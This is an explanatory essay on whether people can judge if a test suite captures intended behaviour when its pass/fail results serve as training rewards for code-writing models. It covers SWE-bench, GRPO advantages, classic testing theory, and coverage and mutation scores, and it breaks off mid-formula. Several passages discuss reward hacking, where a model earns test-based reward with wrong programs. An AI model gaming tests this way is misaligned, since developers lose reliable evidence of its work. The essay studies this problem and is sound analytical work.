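# Can people judge whether a test suite captures the intended behaviour?

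## What a test suite is and how it becomes a training reward

A test suite is a set of tests, each of which runs a program on some input and checks the result. Programmers write suites to find faults in their code and to notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. In recent years, AI developers have also used suites to train models. A model writes programs, and the developers run the tests and reward the model for the programs that pass. If a suite accepts wrong programs or rejects right ones, the model learns the wrong thing, and the developers may never look at the programs themselves. It therefore matters a great deal whether a person can read a suite and tell if it checks the intended behaviour.

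### Tests, oracles and intentions

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes testing a program as giving it a stimulus and observing its response. An oracle is whatever then decides whether the response is right. In an automatic test, the oracle is usually an assertion, a line of code that makes the test fail if the output doesn't meet a stated condition. A person who judges the output is also an oracle. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the final source of such judgements when no automatic oracle is adequate, because people may know of expectations and norms that nobody has written into a formal document.

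Take a small request: write a function that removes the duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining values in the order in which they first appeared. What the person asking wants the function to do is the intended behaviour. The sentence that describes it is a specification, a written statement (in ordinary or formal language) of what a program should do. The tests are a handful of examples:

- on [1, 1, 2] the function must return [1, 2];
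- on [] it must return [];
- on [3, 3] it must return [3].

The intended behaviour, the specification and the tests can easily differ. A specification may refer to duplicates without saying whether 1.0 counts as a duplicate of 1, and the person who asked for the program has probably never thought about it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, says that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. The paper evaluates a training task by whether the instruction expresses the intended task well enough and whether the tests match the instruction, and a task can fail on either count.

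A program that collects the distinct values and sorts them passes all three tests, because in each one the sorted order happens to match the order of first appearance. On [2, 1, 2], it returns [1, 2] instead of the requested [2, 1]. The table compares it with the intended program and two programs with other mistakes that a programmer could easily make, and marks the wrong answers.

| Program | [1, 1, 2] | [] | [3, 3] | [2, 1, 2] | [3, 3, 3] |
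|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps first appearances, as requested | [1, 2] | [] | [3] | [2, 1] | [3] |
| Sorts the distinct values | [1, 2] | [] | [3] | [1, 2] (wrong) | [3] |
| Drops a value only if it equals its neighbour | [1, 2] | [] | [3] | [2, 1, 2] (wrong) | [3] |
| Drops only the second copy of each value | [1, 2] | [] | [3] | [2, 1] | [3, 3] (wrong) |

A fourth test on [2, 1, 2] catches the program that sorts and the one that compares neighbours. The program that drops only second copies still passes, and catching it requires a list with three copies of the same element.

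Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which gives a verdict on some behaviour and none on the rest. Each of the three original assertions gives the correct verdict on its own input, but the sorting program goes wrong on an input for which the suite has no assertion.

### Three judgements about a suite

A single bad test can also make a suite reject a correct program. Suppose somebody adds a test that calls the function on None, Python's marker for a missing value, and requires an error with the exact text "input must be a list", although the request never mentions errors. A program that handles every list correctly but lets Python raise its own error, with different wording, does everything requested and still fails the suite.

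Some real test suites check for details that the model is never given. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, in which a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The test requires a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out) with exact wording. The developers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the model never sees.

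People who ask whether a test suite is "good" may mean any of three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether a single test is correct, which a reader can often check by working out the right output for its input by hand. The second is whether the suite rejects wrong programs. Most of those programs do not exist yet, and the answer depends on tests that nobody has written. A reader could check the three original tests line by line, rightly conclude that each is correct, and still learn nothing about the sorting program. The third is whether the suite accepts every correct program. To judge this, the reader has to imagine other ways of meeting the request and check whether each test would accept them.

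A suite of correct tests is certain to accept every correct program only if the request allows a single answer for each input. Had the request said only "remove the duplicates", both [2, 1] and [1, 2] would be correct for the input [2, 1, 2]. A test that accepts only [2, 1] would then reject a correct program that returns [1, 2], even though the test's expected answer is also correct.

A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes the suite, and a false rejection is a right program that fails it. Test adequacy is how well a suite separates programs that do what the person intended from those that do not. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a false acceptance a "miss" and a false rejection a "false alarm". Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if whatever it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts whatever is right. They measure both against a "ground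 truth" that, they concede, nobody can know except in trivial cases. Papers on training mostly call a false acceptance a "false positive", but a tester who thinks of a reported fault as the positive result may use that term for a false rejection.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

Training tasks for larger programs often follow the pattern of *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers review and may merge. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each repair, and discarded cases that would not install or run or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294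 tasks.

In each task the model receives the text of the issue, on average 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, on average 438,000 lines. It has to produce a change to the code. The reference solution, often called the gold patch, is the change the developers merged, and it edits about 33 lines on average. The model is not given the gold patch or the tests.

Those tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is in place, so they represent the behaviour requested in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which programmers call regression tests, pass both before and after, and are there to catch changes that break something else. A model's change counts as a solution only if all tests in both groups pass. The second group is usually much larger. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have at least two fail-to-pass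 tests, so in the other 60% a single test, though perhaps one with several assertions, checks for the new behaviour. A median of 51 further tests check the old behaviour.

The before-and-after run is a useful but limited check. It shows that the suite rejects one wrong program, the unrepaired code, and accepts one right program, the reference solution. The Qwen Team, whose own pipeline applies the same check, note that it does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction. There is reason to expect mismatches because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to set a standard that any solution could meet. A test that requires the exact wording of a warning does no harm when the same people wrote the warning, but it can fail a solution that words the warning differently.

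OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, to measure leading models because it found too many flaws and leaked answers (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Developers still use the same format for training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real issues and pull requests, across thousands of projects and nine programming languages.

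### From test results to an updated model

A verifiable reward is a training reward that comes from an automatic check, in this case whether a program passes its tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists among earlier work CodeRL, a 2022 method that combined test results with a learned critic, a second model that estimates how good a program is. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common current method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a critic.

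The model first writes several programs for the same task. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) sampled 16 answers to each of the 32 questions in a training step. The questions covered mathematics and logic as well as code.

A machine then runs the tests, and *Li²SAO* (2026) gives the exact procedure for SWE-bench-style tasks. The scoring software opens a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment), resets the code to its state before the repair, and applies the model's change. It then restores the protected test files, which undoes any edits the model made to them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise, so a program that passes 59 out of 60 tests gets 0.

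Next comes the comparison within the group. If r_i is the reward of program i, and the group has G programs, then the program's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A program that does better than its group's average has a positive advantage, and one that does worse has a negative one.

Finally the training algorithm updates the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. In the version that DeepSeek-AI used, it maximises the group average of

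min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_KL

Here ρ_i is the probability of program i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping limits what the algorithm can gain by moving this ratio far from 1, and D_KL, with weight β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. In *DeepSeekMath*, when the reward comes only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer receives the same advantage, so the signal doesn't identify which line led to the reward.

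The duplicate-removal task shows how this works with a faulty suite. Suppose the model writes eight programs, of which four are correct, two sort the distinct values and two crash on every input. The table gives the advantages under three suites. The extra test in the third suite requires an error message that only one of the four correct programs happens to produce.

| Suite | Mean reward | Right programs | Sorting programs | Crashing programs |
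|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three original tests | 0.75 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| The same, plus [2, 1, 2] | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The same four, plus the error message | 0.125 | +2.65 for one, −0.38 for three | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Under the original suite, the algorithm reinforces the call to sort as strongly as correct code. Adding one more test makes it discourage that call instead. If the suite also checks for the error message, three correct programs get the same reward as the ones that crash, and the algorithm strongly reinforces a message that nobody asked for. If none of the eight programs had produced the required wording, all rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. Some set-ups, such as the one in *ExecCritic* (2026), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

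### What a human reader adds in ordinary development

In ordinary development, the test suite is one check among several. A developer whose correct program fails a test can read the failure message, see that the test is too strict, and change it. A wrong program that passes the tests still has to get past a person who reads the code before it goes into the project. In training, a correct program that fails an overly strict test keeps its reward of 0.

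METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an idea of how much that reading catches. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, and these maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. Bad suites do not explain all of these rejections, because some were for style or other aspects of code quality, which the tests were never meant to check. But the maintainers also rejected changes that did not resolve the issue or that broke other code, and those are false acceptances that a reader caught. The models date from mid-2024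 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the proportion may well differ for newer ones.

A training run that relies on tests alone has no such reader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers a step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek-AI preferred rule-based checks such as tests partly because learned reward models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building test environments at very large scale, calls the pass/fail result "a direct and reliable reward". But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such checks, warns that a verifier is itself a program that can fail in its own ways, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong programs.

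People can read a sample of the programs during training, but they cannot read five million. They therefore have to check the reward mostly before the model has written any of the programs that the suite will score, using the issue text, the tests and perhaps the reference solution.

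## What theory says about judging a test suite

In the 1970s computer scientists began to ask when passing a test proves a program correct. Their answers were mostly negative, which helps explain why it is hard to judge a test suite before anyone has written the programs it will score.

### When a pass would be a proof

Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Bougé's *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985) restates their definitions in logical notation. Let D be the set of all inputs, and let OK(d) mean that the program behaves correctly on input d. The program is correct if OK(d) holds for every d in D. A test T is a set of inputs, and it succeeds if OK(t) holds for every t in T.

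Goodenough and Gerhart were less interested in single tests than in the criteria by which people choose them, such as "include a list with a repeated value". They called a criterion

- reliable if all the tests that meet it agree, so that either every one succeeds or every one fails;
- valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test that meets the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, one successful test that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose a test T meets the criterion and succeeds, but the program is wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, some test that meets it fails. Because it is also reliable, T must then fail too, which contradicts the assumption.

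The table judges three criteria for the duplicate remover that sorts the distinct values.

| Criterion | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| One list with at most one element | Yes, every such test succeeds | No, none exposes the fault |
| Any one list | No, [1, 1, 2] succeeds and [2, 1, 2] fails | Yes |
| Any set of lists that includes [2, 1, 2] | Yes, every such test fails | Yes |

The criterion that requires [2, 1, 2] is ideal for the sorting program, but not for the program that drops only the second copy of each value. That program passes a test containing only [2, 1, 2] but fails one that also contains [3, 3, 3], so the criterion is not reliable for it.

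In their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) report Weyuker and Ostrand's finding that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, no test that meets it exposes the fault in the program, so all those tests succeed and the criterion is reliable. For a correct program, every criterion is both, even one that allows only an empty list of tests. To rely on a criterion, a person has to show that either the program is correct or every test meeting the criterion will expose the program's fault. They can't show this from the criterion's wording. Bougé therefore splits testing into running the tests, which a machine can do, and proving that the criterion is ideal, which takes reasoning about the program.

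### Why no procedure supplies a perfect suite

If a function accepts infinitely many possible inputs, no fixed, finite test suite can exclude every wrong program. However many tests the suite has, anyone who knows the test inputs can write a program that stores the right answers for those inputs and returns wrong answers for everything else.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no mechanical procedure can produce a reliable test set for every program, even if it inspects each program before picking the tests. Howden called a test set reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Such a set always exists, because one input on which the program fails is enough if the program is incorrect, and any set is reliable if the program is correct.

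The halting problem gives a short argument for a limit of this kind. No procedure can determine, for every program M, whether M eventually stops. For each M, let P be the program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If P is meant to return 0 on every input, it is correct exactly when M never stops. A strategy that always produced a finite, reliable test set would therefore make it possible to find out whether M ever stops by running P on those tests, which contradicts the halting problem's undecidability. *The Verification Horizon* appeals to Rice's theorem, a more general result that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

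A tester therefore has to assume something about the program to draw a conclusion about all inputs from a finite number of passes. Bougé describes one such assumption, the uniformity hypothesis, which he takes from Weyuker and Ostrand. Testers divide the inputs into groups and assume that if a program handles one member of a group correctly, it handles them all correctly. People who read test suites do much the same. Someone who sees [1, 1, 2] may conclude that the suite covers lists with a repeat. That inference is harmless unless the program treats adjacent and separated copies differently, for example by only comparing neighbours. A reader who has only the suite cannot check the hypothesis because, as Bougé points out, it concerns the program and its specification, not how the tester chose the tests.

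### Adequacy against a set of candidate programs

It is easier to ask whether a suite separates the right program from a particular set of wrong ones. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, give two definitions that go back to work by Budd and Angluin in 1982. A test set T is reliable for a program P, with respect to a correct program C, if agreement on the tests implies agreement everywhere:

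[P(x) = C(x) for all x in T] → P = C

T is adequate with respect to a set of alternative programs if it is reliable with respect to each of them. This means that every alternative that computes something different from P gives a different output from P on at least one test in T. If P is the intended duplicate remover and the alternatives are the three wrong programs from the earlier example, the tests [2, 1, 2] and [3, 3, 3] are together adequate.

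A finite set of alternative programs always has a finite adequate test suite, because one distinguishing input per alternative is enough. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Tech, proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs in the set, so squaring the number of programs only doubles the bound.

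One test can be enough if the programs are restricted. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, studied a small part of Lisp in which programs can only pick pieces out of a nested list and join them together. If two such programs do no redundant work and agree on one input whose elements are all distinct, they agree on every input for which they are defined. Because the elements are distinct, each element of the output can be traced to its position in the input, so one output is enough to work out what the program does.

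For richer sets of programs, generating adequate tests automatically can be impossible. Budd and colleagues proved that an automatic method for generating adequate tests for P exists only if a procedure can decide whether P is equivalent to any given program in the set. The method would provide such a procedure, because two programs are equivalent exactly when their outputs agree on all the adequate tests. No procedure can decide equivalence for most interesting classes of programs, so the set must be chosen carefully. Budd and colleagues chose programs "close" to the one under test. They relied on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption behind mutation testing that a competent programmer who understands the task writes something correct or nearly so.

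Bergadano and Gunetti doubted that any general-purpose set of alternatives would be useful, because each problem has its own likely errors. They asked the programmer to describe the alternatives, and generated tests as follows:

1. Find an alternative that agrees with P on all the tests so far.
2. Look for an input on which the two differ, and add it to the tests. If the two are equivalent, discard the alternative.
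3. Repeat until no alternative is left.

Starting from [1, 1, 2], the procedure might find the sorting program, add [2, 1, 2] to exclude it, find the program that drops only second copies, and add [3, 3, 3] to exclude that. Bergadano and Gunetti proved that the resulting test suite is adequate if the set of programs is finite and equivalence within it is decidable. Their software stops searching for a differing input after a time limit, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

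A person who judges a suite by reading it has to carry out step 1 in their head. They can usually work out whether some test catches each wrong program they think of, but their judgement doesn't account for the ones that don't occur to them. For example, a fifth duplicate remover might record the values it has already seen in a Python set. It is right on every list of numbers but crashes on a list of lists, because a Python set cannot hold lists. The suite with [2, 1, 2] and [3, 3, 3] is adequate against the three earlier wrong programs, but becomes inadequate when this one is added to them.

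The competent programmer hypothesis fits a developer who is trying to do the task, but it is a much weaker guide to the output of a model rewarded only for passing the tests. The model's mistakes also change during training. *The Verification Horizon* describes counterexamples to a stated intention as hard to predict or enumerate, and argues that optimisation widens the gap between the intention and the tests. So a reviewer may correctly judge that a suite rejects the wrong programs an early version of a model tends to write, yet learn little about whether it will reject the wrong programs a later version writes.

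Weyuker, in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986), instead listed properties that any reasonable notion of adequacy should have. Some of her axioms exclude silly criteria by requiring that every program have an adequate test set, that the empty set never be adequate, and that adding tests to an adequate set leave it adequate. The more interesting axioms state that tests adequate for one program may not be adequate for a related one. Two programs can compute the same function and still need different tests. Tests that are adequate for a whole program can be inadequate for one of its components, and tests that are adequate for each component can be inadequate for the whole.

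These axioms matter for a training suite because the same tests score every solution, however the model writes it. Tests that exercise the reference solution thoroughly may exercise little of another. For example, a model might write separate, faster code for lists of more than a thousand elements, which a suite of short lists would never run.

### The oracle problem

Goodenough and Gerhart took OK(d) for granted. In their theory, whoever runs a test knows the right answer, so a failed test always proves a fault. Barr and colleagues define the "oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input. They argue that it has received much less attention than the generation of test inputs, which researchers have studied for decades. They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 concerned oracles based on specifications and only 56 dealt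 with situations where no automatic oracle exists.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, add the oracle to the theory. They define the specification s as the true requirements, which may differ from what any document records. For a test t and a program p, corr(t, p, s) means that p meets s on t, and o(t, p) means that the oracle passes p on t. An oracle is complete if corr(t, p, s) implies o(t, p), and sound if o(t, p) implies corr(t, p, s).

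Either implication can fail. An oracle may require exactly 1⅓ and reject 1.3334, although the application doesn't need more precision than that. An oracle can also pass a faulty program, because, as Staats and colleagues note, oracles often check only part of a program's output or internal state. A test might run the duplicate remover on [2, 1, 2] and assert only that the result has two elements. The sorting program passes, even though this input exposes its fault. A reader therefore has to judge the inputs and the assertions together, and Staats and colleagues conclude that comparisons between criteria for choosing tests make sense only if the oracle stays the same.

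Barr and colleagues allow that one could argue on philosophical grounds that a person is the perfect oracle, if correctness is whatever that person judges it to be. On that view, whoever asked for the duplicate remover decides whether 1.0 is a copy of 1, but they can only judge outputs they have considered. Bergadano and Gunetti remark that without a specification the correct program is the one the tester has in mind, which they call "not a very informative concept". Judging is harder still for a hired reviewer, who has to reconstruct somebody else's intention from an issue report and some code.

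### How likely a passing program is to be right

Without a guarantee, one can still ask how probable it is that a program which passes is right. Let p be the share of right programs among a model's attempts, a the share of right programs that the suite accepts, and b the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Bayes' rule gives

P(right | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If a suite accepts 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, and 30% of 1,000 attempts are right, then 285 of the 300 right programs pass, as do 70 of the 700 wrong ones. So 285 of the 355 passing programs are right, or about 80%. If only 5% of attempts are right, about 48 right programs and 95 wrong ones pass, and the figure drops to 33%. The table adds two more success rates and a stricter suite that also accepts 95% of right programs.

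| Share of attempts that are right | Passing programs that are right, b = 10% | Passing programs that are right, b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 80% | 98% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |

The same suite can thus be decent evidence on easy tasks and poor evidence on hard ones. If 5% of attempts are right, the suite can accept only about one in 380 wrong programs if 95% of passing programs are to be right. False rejections matter less to this calculation. If the suite accepted half of the right programs instead of 95%, the 33% would fall to 21%, whereas cutting b tenfold would raise it by 50 points.

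A reviewer learns nothing about p from reading the tests, because p depends on the model and the task. The value of b depends on the suite, but also on which wrong programs the model writes and how often. For example, a suite might accept 2% of the wrong programs that students write and 20% of those from a particular model. To estimate b by reading the tests, a person would have to imagine the likely wrong programs and guess how common each one is.

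### Sampling until a program passes

Developers also use test suites after training, by sampling programs from a model until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl and colleagues, examines this practice. Resampling is appealing because researchers have found that the share of tasks with at least one correct solution among the samples keeps rising predictably as the number of samples grows. With a perfect checker, a developer could keep sampling until a correct solution appeared. Unit tests are imperfect checkers, so sampling also stops when a wrong program passes.

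On each attempt, a right program passes with probability p·a and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)·b. If neither happens, the model tries again. If the attempts are independent, the first program to pass is right with probability p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b), as before. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but don't change the chance that the passing program is right. The table shows the result when 5% of attempts are right, for the suite with a = 95% and b = 10% and for a suite that accepts no wrong programs.

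| Maximum attempts | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Nothing passes | Ends with a right program if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 86% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 21% | 39% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 99% |

With ten attempts instead of one, the developer gets a correct program more than five times as often. Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds only seven percentage points, and most of the newly "solved" tasks have wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the result of Stroebl and colleagues as showing that false acceptances set a ceiling that more computing cannot raise.

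The ceiling of 33% assumes that every task has the same a and b. But Zhang stresses that in real suites the errors are concentrated in particular tasks, and that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose that the suites for one task in ten accept every wrong program and the others accept none. On average the suites still accept 10% of wrong programs, and after one attempt per task it is still the case that only a third of the passing programs are right. With unlimited attempts, though, the developer ends up with a right program on about 90% of tasks, because repeated sampling always succeeds when the suite is sound and rarely does otherwise. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the result, and a reviewer who could pick out the bad suites would help a great deal. Running the tests again would not help, since they would return the same wrong verdict.

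### What the impossibility results leave open

People may still judge ordinary test suites well, because Howden's theorem rules out only a mechanical strategy that works for every program. A strategy or a careful reader could still succeed on nearly all the programs anyone submits. The program in the halting argument was constructed only for that argument. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure decides every statement of arithmetic. Someone who can read both a short function and its tests can often prove the function correct.

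A suite can be useful without being perfect. If 30% of attempts are right, lowering the false acceptance rate from 10% to 2% raises the share of right programs among those that pass from 80% to 95%. Zhu and colleagues describe how researchers turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations after the negative results of the 1970s. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that the only obvious way to measure directly how many faults a suite detects is to have a list of all the faults, and anyone with that list would not need to test. They argue that such an approximation could still help people choose between suites if it correlates moderately with fault detection. With a rank correlation of 0.3, for example, the suite with the higher score is roughly twice as likely to be the better one as the worse one. They argue that whether any measure achieves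 this across real programs is a statistical question.

The theory identifies what a reader has to imagine when judging a test suite, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often people manage it. They might do well on a function of ten lines and badly on a codebase of several hundred thousand lines. To find out, an experimenter has to compare people's verdicts with independent evidence about the suites, such as the results of running them against a set of incorrect programs. A suite that catches every program in the set is adequate only relative to that set, so the comparison depends on which programs are chosen.

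## Code coverage and mutation scores as evidence of adequacy

Developers seldom have a collection of realistic wrong programs to run a test suite against, but software can calculate two scores from just the program and its tests. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The mutation score is the share of small deliberate changes to the program that make at least one test fail. Researchers have studied both for decades, and some now use them as rewards for models that write tests.

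### Which code the tests run

The duplicate remover might look like this in Python:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that run during the tests. Branch coverage, which some tools call decision coverage, is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur. Here the condition after "if" has to be true at least once and false at least once, and the loop has to both run and finish. The test on [1, 1, 2] does all of this alone, because the function keeps the first 1, skips the second, keeps the 2 and returns. So the three original tests have full statement and branch coverage, although they accept the program that sorts. They can also have full coverage of the sorting program, because it can be a single line that every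 test runs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a stricter kind of coverage, called MC/DC, for the most critical aircraft software. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome. MC/DC would make no difference here, because the only "if" has a single condition.

Coverage also doesn't depend on the assertions. If the test on [1, 1, 2] only asserted that the result is not None, coverage would still be 100%, and a function that returned its input unchanged would pass. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs.

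### Which small changes the tests catch

Mutation testing does depend on the assertions. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as + replaced by −, < by <=, or "and" by "or". These copies are the mutants.
2. Run the suite on every mutant.
3. Count the mutants on which at least one test fails. Testers say that the suite "kills" them.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, and divide the number caught by the number that remain.

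No test can catch an equivalent mutant, because it behaves the same as the original program. If the condition in the duplicate remover were "result.count(x) == 0", changing == to <= would produce one, since a count is never negative. No procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants or take a shortcut. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used the common shortcut of assuming that any mutant missed by a project's full suite was equivalent, which excluded 35% of the mutants in one project. This gives the full suite a perfect score by definition, so the scores can be used to compare parts of a suite but not to judge whether the whole suite is adequate.

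Three obvious mutants of the duplicate remover are:

- the condition inverted, which returns [] on [1, 1, 2];
- the condition deleted, which returns [1, 1, 2];
- each new value inserted at the front of the result instead of the end, which returns [2, 1].

The required answer is [1, 2], so the first of the original tests catches all three. The table compares three suites.

| Suite | Statement and branch coverage | Mutants caught | Sorting program |
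|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] must not return None | 100% | 0 of 3 | Accepted |
| The three original tests | 100% | 3 of 3 | Accepted |
| [2, 1, 2] must return [2, 1] | 100% | 3 of 3 | Rejected |

The mutation score exposes the useless assertion, which coverage does not, but it rates the last two suites as equally good.

A mutant that changed "x not in result" to "x not in result[-1:]" would have helped. It compares each value only with the last one kept, and it passes all three original tests. A developer who saw it survive might well add a test on [2, 1, 2], which happens to reject the sorting program too. But a tool that changes only operators, constants and whole conditions would never make that edit.

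Mutation testing assumes that programmers write correct or nearly correct programs (the competent programmer hypothesis) and that tests which catch small faults usually catch larger ones too (the coupling effect). Groce and colleagues call the empirical evidence for both interesting but not completely compelling. The sorting program is an exception to both, because it shares almost no code with the version above and passes tests that catch every small fault on the list.

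### Whether higher scores go with more faults found

Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the developer-written tests of five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. They measured three kinds of coverage for each suite and the share of mutants it caught.

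Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants caught was 0.79 to 0.95. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations always fell, but by very different amounts. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it practically disappeared. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting the share of mutants caught. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but not as a target.

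Part of the correlation between coverage and mutants caught is built in, because a suite with higher coverage reaches more mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also divided the number of mutants each suite caught by the number of mutants on the lines it ran. In one database project, the correlation between coverage and this measure was −0.35 when they ignored suite size. The project's higher-coverage suites ran a lot of extra code without checking it well.

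Mutants are not real faults, and Groce and colleagues object that the recent coverage studies nearly all treat them as if they were. Mutation tools spread mutants evenly through a program, usually with at least one per statement, whereas nobody knows how real faults are distributed. The relationship between coverage and real faults could be much weaker than either of the two links that connect them. For ordinary (Pearson) correlations, if the two links are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the ends can lie anywhere in the range

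r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If coverage correlates at 0.7 with the mutation score, and the mutation score correlates at 0.7 with fault detection, the correlation between coverage and fault detection can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

There is some direct evidence for the second link. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to known faults in several programs, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A larger study by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, used about 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs with 321,000 lines in total. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests from before the fix, which had missed it, with the tests from after the fix. They also generated suites automatically. Suites that detected the real fault tended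 to catch more mutants, and this remained true after they controlled for coverage. The mutation score was also more strongly related to fault detection than statement coverage was.

Groce and colleagues point out that the study mainly shows that suites that detect more faults also catch more mutants. Someone who relies on the mutation score needs the converse to be true, that suites that catch more mutants also detect more faults.

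*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* measures how closely 32,002 mutants are coupled to 144 real faults by comparing how many tests fail and why. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. For the other 49%, a suite could catch the mutants and still lack the kind of test that exposes the fault.

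### The dispute over suite size

Larger suites tend to have higher coverage, catch more mutants and detect more faults. A correlation between either score and fault detection might therefore reflect only the number of tests, which is easier to measure. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) argued that suite size largely explains the correlation for mutation scores. They used 231 of the same real faults, pooled the human-written and generated tests for each one, and drew thousands of random suites. The correlation between mutants caught and fault detection was moderate to strong when they ignored suite size, but negligible to weak when they held it fixed.

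Researchers had a similar disagreement about coverage. Gopinath and colleagues (2014) compared 250 Java projects, each with its own complete suite, and found that statement coverage strongly predicted the share of mutants caught, and that suite size did not improve the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of the disagreement, later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that drawing random suites of a fixed size is a bad way to settle the question.

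One of their objections is statistical. A suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome has a maximum well below 1. If the score has a normal distribution and a share p of the suites detect the fault, the maximum is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π · p(1 − p))

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is 0.80 for p = 0.5, 0.58 for p = 0.9 and 0.27 for p = 0.99. An observed correlation of 0.25 looks weak, but in the last case it is almost as strong as it could be.

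Random suites often produce such extreme values of p. If K of the N tests in a pool detect the fault, a random suite of n tests detects it with probability

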